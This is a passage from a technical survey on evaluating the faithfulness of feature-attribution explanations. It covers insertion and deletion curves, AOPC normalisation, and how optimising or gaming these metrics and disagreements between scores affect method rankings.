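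With the ViT-B/16 classifier, AHA scored 0.473 for insertion minus deletion on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over three fillers. TIS, which removes subsets of the transformer's image tokens, scored 0.496. MDA, which optimises the metrics separately for each image, scored 0.456 and took 13.6 seconds per image, compared with 0.016 seconds for AHA. Three extra training steps on each test image raised AHA's score to 0.527.

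Without the extra steps, AHA's score reflects how well it predicts a good order for a new image, but with them the score also partly reflects optimising the metric on that image, as a beam search does. On two measures that neither version optimised, TIS remained ahead for this classifier. On one of them, Schinagl and colleagues dimmed each pixel according to its attribution score, and the classifier became more confident on 45.6% of images with TIS and on 42.3% with the refined AHA.

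AHA's maps follow object outlines closely, but this is weak evidence about the classifier because the outlines may come from DINOv3, a separate and powerful vision model inside the explainer.

### A higher score through a different route

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against optimising the curve. Zhang and McMillan examine whether an image that regains the original prediction during insertion does so through the same internal computation as the original image. They call a change in this computation "pathway rerouting".

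Zhang and McMillan's optimiser, EQO, learns five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of an image, using gradient descent to raise the output for the target class. Averaging the masks gives one score per pixel, which an ordinary insertion test can use. They tested the result on 3,000 ImageNet images per classifier.

To find out whether the score depends on the original computation, they used the following procedure:

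1. On the intact image, switch off the channel in the network's last feature block whose loss lowers the class probability most. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same kind of pattern.
2. Keep switching off channels this way until the probability has halved.
3. Compute the insertion curve again with those channels off, and divide the new area by the original one.

A ratio near 1 means that the inserted pixels hardly needed the channels behind the original prediction.

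| Ranking | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 ratio | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO, strict filter | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| EQO, loose filter | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
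| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |

EQO's insertion areas are far larger than those of the existing methods in the comparison, which reached at most 0.487 on VGG16 and 0.566 on ResNet50. Yet EQO kept about 80% of its area when the important channels were switched off, while the other methods kept 36% to 46%. In a control on VGG16, switching off the same number of random channels changed almost nothing, so the number of missing channels does not explain the other methods' drop.

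EQO had worse deletion areas than the other methods, which might have been a warning. But the usual combined score, insertion minus deletion, would have hidden the problem, because on VGG16 it is 0.544 for EQO and 0.386 for Lift-CAM, the best existing method in the comparison.

A second test started from an entirely black image. Zhang and McMillan used EQO to try to make the classifier predict each of 999 other classes in turn, and it succeeded in 92.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the network. The image held no evidence for any class, so all of it came from the mask. The mask could draw a pattern by mixing black with the filler, which was the average colour of the training images. Blending two colours at each pixel gives the optimiser more freedom than an ordinary ranking does.

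They also measured how far the network's internal activations moved from their values on the intact image. EQO changed the size of the activations by far the most, but Integrated Gradients changed their direction more than EQO did. Since existing explanations also push the network into unusual states, activation changes alone are weak evidence of rerouting.

The filters in the table come from their remedy, ClipGrad. During optimisation, the strict version blocks any update that would push an internal activation further from its value on the intact image. The loose version only stops inactive units from switching on. With the strict filter, the ratio fell into the range of the existing methods, and the black-image test succeeded in 0.1% of cases. EQO also lost about nine-tenths of its insertion lead over the best existing method. This suggests that most of the gain from unrestricted optimisation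 on these networks came through the alternative routes.

The result is less clear for transformers. On DeiT-Small, EQO passed the black-image test in 99.5% of cases, but a patch-based version of the ratio was 0.453 for EQO and 0.467 for AttnLRP, an existing method. Zhang and McMillan also acknowledge that switching off channels can itself create unnatural states, that their ratio has no threshold for calling an explanation unfaithful, and that realistic fillers might reduce rerouting.

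Their findings and Zhou and Shah's checks are compatible. A search has less room to exploit the model when the units are larger and fewer, and a sentence of 19 words allows far fewer patterns than an image of 50,176 pixels with soft masks. EQO also optimised insertion alone, whereas the beam search optimised both curves.

### Two readings of a solved metric

Zhou and Shah treat the search as a legitimate explainer. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency define a good explanation, the order that optimises them is the best explanation, and a heuristic that approximates it is unnecessary. A model that keeps its prediction when only three given words remain does so regardless of how those words were found.

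They add that any definition of an explanation can also serve as a metric. For example, an evaluator could score explanations by their distance from LIME's output, and LIME would score best. The distinction between a definition and an evaluation is partly habit, so a high score is meaningful only if there are independent reasons to trust the metric.

Even someone who rejects the searched order as an explanation can use it as a reference point, as in the percentages above. Gu and colleagues report the number of model runs alongside such scores and compare these counts only among methods that work by running the model forwards.

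The opposing reading is that a search that treats the model as a black box cannot show that an explanation of what happens inside is correct. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how little the score can depend on the explanation, by changing the model and keeping the explanations the same. It adds a small detector that recognises whether a text is an original review, the top 10% of its words, or the review without those words. The modified model classifies original reviews as before, but returns full confidence in the predicted class for the top words alone and zero for the remainder.

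On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while classification accuracy stayed the same. The comprehensiveness of random explanations rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved with the ordinary classifier.

On real reviews, the wrapped model and the original give essentially the same predictions and explanations, yet the wrapped model gets a far better faithfulness score. The score arguably reflects a real difference in behaviour, but that difference appears only on texts that nobody would submit. Hsia and colleagues also gamed an evaluation that uses a model trained on masked text, by letting the choice of highlighted words encode the predicted label. Training on masked inputs therefore does not prevent all such gaming.

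The two readings differ over what an explanation should describe. An order found by search is a good answer to the question of which parts of the input are enough for a prediction, or destroy it when removed, under a given removal operator. But an explanation with a good curve can still be wrong about how the model reached its prediction on the intact input. Zhou and Shah themselves propose a test that doesn't rely on the curves, which is to measure whether people who have the explanation do better at a task such as spotting a spurious correlation.

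### How close joint attributions come to solving the metric

A joint attribution can unintentionally come close to optimising the metric directly. With Harsanyi dividends, the score of each subset of features equals the model's output on that subset, so searching for a deletion order is the same kind of search as Zhou and Shah's.

A change to the A, B, C model shows the risk. Suppose the model now outputs 13 instead of 5 when only A and B remain, while all its other outputs stay the same, including 14 on the full input. The best insertion order is now A, B, C, with outputs of 4, 13 and 14, which sum to 31. The Harsanyi dividends represent the change as a joint contribution of 8 from A and B, plus a term of −8 for all three features together that cancels it on the full input. The explanation is exact for every subset, but it includes an interaction between A and B that may exist only because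 the model has never seen an input without C.

An explanation that relevance propagation computes from the full input would not normally pick up such a quirk. If the explanation still predicts 5 for A and B, the search returns B, C, A and the curve sums to 25. This less exact explanation gets the lower score, although it may describe the original computation better. Errors in a relevance propagation explanation tend to lower its curve, whereas a search that runs the model tends to get a higher curve from the model's quirks. A good curve is therefore stronger evidence for GNN-LRP than for an explanation made by running the model on the subsets being tested.

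Joint attributions have one advantage over a searched order, which contains only ranks, because they predict the output at every step. An evaluator can plot those predictions beside the actual curve, but this tests the attributions only if the predictions could be wrong, as they could with propagation-based scores.

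## Whether different scores agree

Deletion areas, insertion areas, sufficiency and retraining scores are all meant to measure faithfulness, but they often disagree. Some of the disagreement is noise, and some would remain even with perfect measurements because the scores test different claims about the model.

### Three scores with three different winners

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega call two scores rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They prove that every pair among sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity is rank-non-equivalent. Infidelity is the average squared gap, over various alterations of the input, between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs, so lower is better.

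Their proof uses a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness evaluate each explanation's top two features, while infidelity removes one feature at a time.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
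|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure. The explanation with scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it comes last on the other two measures. Feature 1 adds 12 to the output when the other three features are present, but when only features 1 and 2 are present, the output is just 1.

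The model is fairly ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in trained networks.

### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices that every such score involves. They write the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ as

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big],$$

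where $\nu$ is the distribution of altered inputs that the evaluator compares with the original, $\ell$ rates the model's response to one altered input, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the ratings into a single number, usually by averaging them. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, use the same rating, which is the output lost. They differ only in $\nu$, because comprehensiveness removes one set of features and AOPC removes the top $k$ for many values of $k$.

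They rewrote eight existing scores in this form and sorted them by the claim each one tests:

- The attribution values predict or track changes in the output (infidelity, correlation over random subsets).
- The output depends on the top features (comprehensiveness, AOPC).
- The top features are enough to support the output (sufficiency, insertion area).

Retraining tests such as ROAR fall outside the framework because they change the model.

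A list of attribution values does not show which of these claims is meant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators should choose a score based on how the explanation will be used, and they give credit decisions as an example. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking the reasons with the largest Shapley values.

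Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives each of the first two features 2, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

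Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so the notice would omit both. The credit example therefore doesn't settle how to treat interactions, although it does support comparing applicants with someone close to the approval threshold.

The choice of score means more if researchers make it before seeing the results, because they can usually find a purpose that suits the most flattering score. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution.

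### Why MoRF and LeRF can reverse a ranking

Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, argue that conflicts between MoRF and LeRF are partly unavoidable because features share information. In their example, a photograph of a ship, one explanation gives high scores to pixels scattered over the whole picture, and another gives them to entire regions such as the ship.

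An explanation that highlights scattered pixels does badly under MoRF because removing those pixels leaves their neighbours, which show much the same thing, so the output stays high. It does well under LeRF because keeping only those pixels preserves a little of every part of the image. An explanation that covers whole regions gets the opposite results.

The earlier model with redundant features is a numerical example of this. D and E add 6 to the output whether one or both are present, and F always adds 4. The table lists the output after one, two and three removals.

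| Ranking | MoRF outputs | MoRF sum (lower is better) | LeRF outputs | LeRF sum (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, F, E | 10, 6, 0 | 16 | 10, 6, 0 | 16 |
| D, E, F | 10, 4, 0 | 14 | 6, 6, 0 | 12 |
| F, D, E | 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 10, 4, 0 | 14 |

The ranking D, F, E resembles the scattered pixels because it separates the two redundant features. Of the three rankings, it is the best under LeRF and the worst under MoRF. The filler does not cause this disagreement, so a better removal operator would not fix it.

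Qin and colleagues propose fixing the number and size of the selected regions, then reporting how well the selected part and the remaining part each support the prediction. One method counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures. By that rule, the order F, D, E beats D, E, F in the table, but D, F, E is not comparable with either. An evaluator who wants a single winner would have to decide how much each measure matters.

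### Negative scores

Negative scores are another source of conflict. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on one image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The edge detector served as a baseline because it does not use the network. They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels.

Under MoRF, gradient × input and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best. Under LeRF the order reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. It gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little information.

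Gradient × input and SHAP did worse than random under LeRF, which removes the pixels with the most negative scores first. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise its output. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods did better than random.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, found a related problem in ROAR. When the evaluator removes the highest-scored features, those with negative scores remain. These often lie on the object itself, because classes share parts and a feature may support another class more strongly. The retrained network then learns the class from them, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation looks poor.

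In small experiments by Cai and colleagues, all three gradient-based methods did worse than random under ROAR with 90% of the features removed. When they kept the top 10% and retrained, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets. They recommend one test that keeps the highest-scored features and another that removes features by the absolute size of their scores, with the area between the two accuracy curves as a summary. They retrain only the network's final layer, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

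They argue for the new tests partly because the results match theory, which leads them to expect Integrated Gradients to score best. A test chosen for that reason would be weak evidence that Integrated Gradients is good. However, the tests do not always give the expected result. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had an area of 21.5 for a ResNet50 classifier but only 3.3 for SwinT, a transformer.

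Interactions between inputs may explain the collapse. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of 0, although changing either one alone changes the output. A joint attribution gives 1 to each input and −2 to the pair.

### Rankings that change from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues also borrowed a test from psychology, where researchers ask whether several raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods by their scores, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

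$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} .$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The highest value was 0.48, for MoRF with the average colour as filler, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. With random colours, it fell to 0.13. A method that scores best on average may therefore score worse than another on a given image. The averages were precise because they covered 10,000 images, so a benchmark can rank methods reliably overall and still be a poor guide to the quality of any single explanation.

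*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses this test and notes that reliability is a necessary condition for validity. That holds when the same thing is measured repeatedly, but each image is a different thing to measure. One method may be more faithful on some images than on others, and a score that measured faithfulness perfectly would then have a low alpha.

Scoring the same image with a different filler is closer to repeating a measurement. For MoRF, scores using average and random colours as fillers had a correlation across images of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the attribution method. In a related result, Picard and colleagues found that changing the filler changes the ranking of the attribution methods.

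MoRF and LeRF scores were positively correlated for every method, from 0.11 for edge detection to 0.77 for SHAP. A positive correlation here means that the two tests tend to disagree. Both scores are AOPC values, which measure how far the output fell. A large fall is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF, so an explanation that did well on an image under MoRF tended to do badly on it under LeRF. This may simply be because the model's confidence falls quickly on some images, whichever pixels the evaluator removes.

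Scores for different attribution methods were also correlated across images, by 0.47 to 0.67 on average for MoRF. Tomsett and colleagues count this as reliability, but it also suggests that AOPC depends heavily on the image. They tested only one network and one dataset, and present the results as showing that such scores can be unreliable.

### Areas on different scales

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show that areas also depend on the model, even when the explanation is perfect. For example, suppose two additive models each have four features and an output of 1. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Sorting by the true contributions gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both explanations are exactly right, and the scores differ only because the second model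 relies on fewer features.

Interactions make the scales differ even more. Consider these two models, where each feature is either present or absent:

- The OR model gives 0.7 if feature 1 or 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 or 4 is.
- The AND model gives 0.7 if features 1 and 2 are both present, plus 0.3 if features 3 and 4 both are.

Over all removal orders, the AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model. The worst possible explanation of the AND model therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness than the best possible explanation of the OR model.

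Normalised AOPC, or NAOPC, rescales the value by the limits for each model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}} .$$

The formula in Edin and colleagues' algorithm gives the best order a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. The equation in their main text instead subtracts the maximum in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0.

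They find the limits by trying every order for short texts and using beam search for longer ones. They compared the rankings before and after normalisation, using twelve language models and eight attribution methods. The table gives Kendall rank correlations, where 1 means normalisation left the order unchanged.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
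|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mostly changes which model seems easiest to explain and largely preserves the ranking of attribution methods. For a single input it cannot change the ranking, because it only shifts and stretches the scale. Averaging normalised scores over inputs can change the ranking, because inputs with a narrow range then count for more.

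Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC across models. In one, Hase, Xie and Bansal compared a classifier trained in the ordinary way with one trained on masked texts. The fall in comprehensiveness they reported may partly reflect a change in scale.

Normalised scores also depend on the model. The beam search that sets their range looks for the most extreme deletion orders, so a model's odd reactions to broken text can widen the range and lower the scores of ordinary explanations. Edin and colleagues report a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another with the same attribution method. They suspect that the second model violates the method's assumptions, but a range widened by odd reactions could also explain the difference.

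With a beam width of 5, computing the limits takes about a minute for a text of 100 words and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens. AG-News required a width of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some features there matter only when the search removes them together.

NAOPC is undefined when every removal order gives the same curve, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This happens, for example, when the model's output is the product of all its features. NAOPC also assumes a single removal order, so the score can exceed 1 if an evaluator chooses a separate set of features for each size.

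### Scores that use the values

A deletion curve depends only on how the attributions rank the features, so multiplying every attribution score by ten, or replacing the scores with their ranks, leaves the curve unchanged. Other metrics test the attribution values themselves by comparing the outputs predicted from them with the model's actual outputs on many subsets of the features.

Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features of a fixed size $n$ and correlates the fall in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. Because it is a correlation, it does not depend on the scale of the scores. Adding a constant to every score does not change it either, since all the sets are the same size and every sum shifts by the same amount.

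Squared-error scores such as infidelity do depend on the scale. Baniecki and colleagues define a version called $p$-faithfulness, which suits joint attributions:

$$\mathfrak{F}_p = \sum_{S \subseteq N} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{|N|-|S|}\,\big(f(S) - \hat f(S)\big)^2 .$$

Here $\hat f(S)$ is the subset score, and the weight is the probability of drawing $S$ if each feature stays with probability $p$. Lower values are better. Like the rank correlation over random masks in the caption benchmark, this metric needs no ordering, so we can use it to evaluate a joint attribution without a search.

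Which attribution does better can depend on the choice of $p$. For the A, B, C model, the table compares the Shapley values with the scores 4, 1 and 1, which leave out the joint contribution of 8 from B and C.

| Explanation | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores 4, 5, 5 (Shapley values) | 6.72 | 8 | 6.72 |
| Single scores 4, 1, 1 | 5.76 | 16 | 31.36 |
| All joint terms | 0 | 0 | 0 |

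The Shapley values have an error of $32p(1-p)$ and the scores 4, 1 and 1 have an error of $64p^2$, so the Shapley values have the larger error when $0 < p < 1/3$ and the smaller error when $p > 1/3$. For every $p$, however, the Shapley order gives better insertion and deletion sums than the order A, B, C.

In this model, faithfulness correlation depends even more on which subsets the evaluator removes. When the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the correlation is 1 for the Shapley values and −1 for the scores 4, 1 and 1. Both correlations change sign when the evaluator removes two at a time, because removing A with either B or C lowers the output by 13, while removing B and C together lowers it by only 10, although they have the largest Shapley values.

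One score per feature is not enough to pass some value-based tests. Sensitivity-n requires the scores of any $n$ features to add up to the output lost when those features are removed. Edin and colleagues point out that this is impossible for a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present. Removing either feature alone doesn't change the output, so both scores must be 0, but removing both lowers it by 1, so the scores must add up to 1. Scores of 1 for each feature and a joint term of −1 for the pair satisfy both conditions, because removing either feature also removes the joint term.

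The zeros in the last row of the table are not evidence of faithfulness if the joint terms are Harsanyi dividends, because the dividends are calculated from the outputs being tested.

### Costs and choice of subsets

The exact sum in $p$-faithfulness covers $2^{|N|}$ subsets, so Baniecki and colleagues estimate it from random ones. When there are many explanations, this can take fewer model runs than curves. For ten explanations of an input with 80 features, deletion and insertion curves take about 1,600 runs, while a thousand random subsets take 1,000 in total because the same outputs can test all ten explanations.

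Most heatmaps are not on the scale of the model's output, so a squared error would be meaningless for them. Baniecki and colleagues therefore compared methods by rank correlation over the random subsets. This solves the problem of scale but not the problem of which subsets to choose.

Setting $p = 0.5$ gives every subset equal weight, but most subsets of a large input keep about half its features. As with the masks in the caption benchmark, the score then barely covers the ends of a deletion curve, where almost all or almost none of the features remain. The score and the curve can disagree because they test different parts of the same explanation.

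### How much agreement researchers have measured

*DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that process documents, compares how different scores rank explanation methods across all its datasets and models. AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and ABPC, which measures the area between the two removal curves, agreed strongly with one another. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with these four, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and a monotonicity score did not correlate with the other scores.

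Faithfulness correlation agrees with the deletion curves and infidelity does not, possibly because only infidelity penalises attributions that have the right proportions but the wrong scale.

Tomsett and colleagues found much weaker agreement on individual images. Their value-based score is the correlation between single-pixel losses and attribution scores. Its correlation with the MoRF area ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Different scores can rank methods similarly when averaged over a benchmark, even if they disagree on individual explanations.

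Agreement alone does not show which score to trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a score favours the more faithful of two explanations. Since nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, the test pairs real explanations with random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better on this test than the other scores. But a score that can tell a real explanation from a random one may still be unable to separate two good explanations.

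Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) directly measured the gap between rankings and values in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They tested 16 accurate models of house prices and 27 of wine quality, both tabular datasets. One check was whether shifting the highest-scored feature moved the prediction more than shifting the lowest-scored one. Another was whether the ratio of the two highest scores roughly matched the ratio of those features' effects on the prediction. The table gives the share of violations.

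| Dataset | Explanation | Order wrong | Ratio wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | SHAP | 6% | 51% |
| House prices | LIME | 6% | 33% |
| Wine quality | SHAP | 26% | 70% |
| Wine quality | LIME | 20% | 69% |

The order check is easier because it compares only the two extremes, so the gap partly reflects how the checks differ in difficulty. Still, an attribution can rank features well and misstate how much they matter. For joint attributions, such errors can also change the order, because a search chooses the next feature by adding up the scores of single features and groups.
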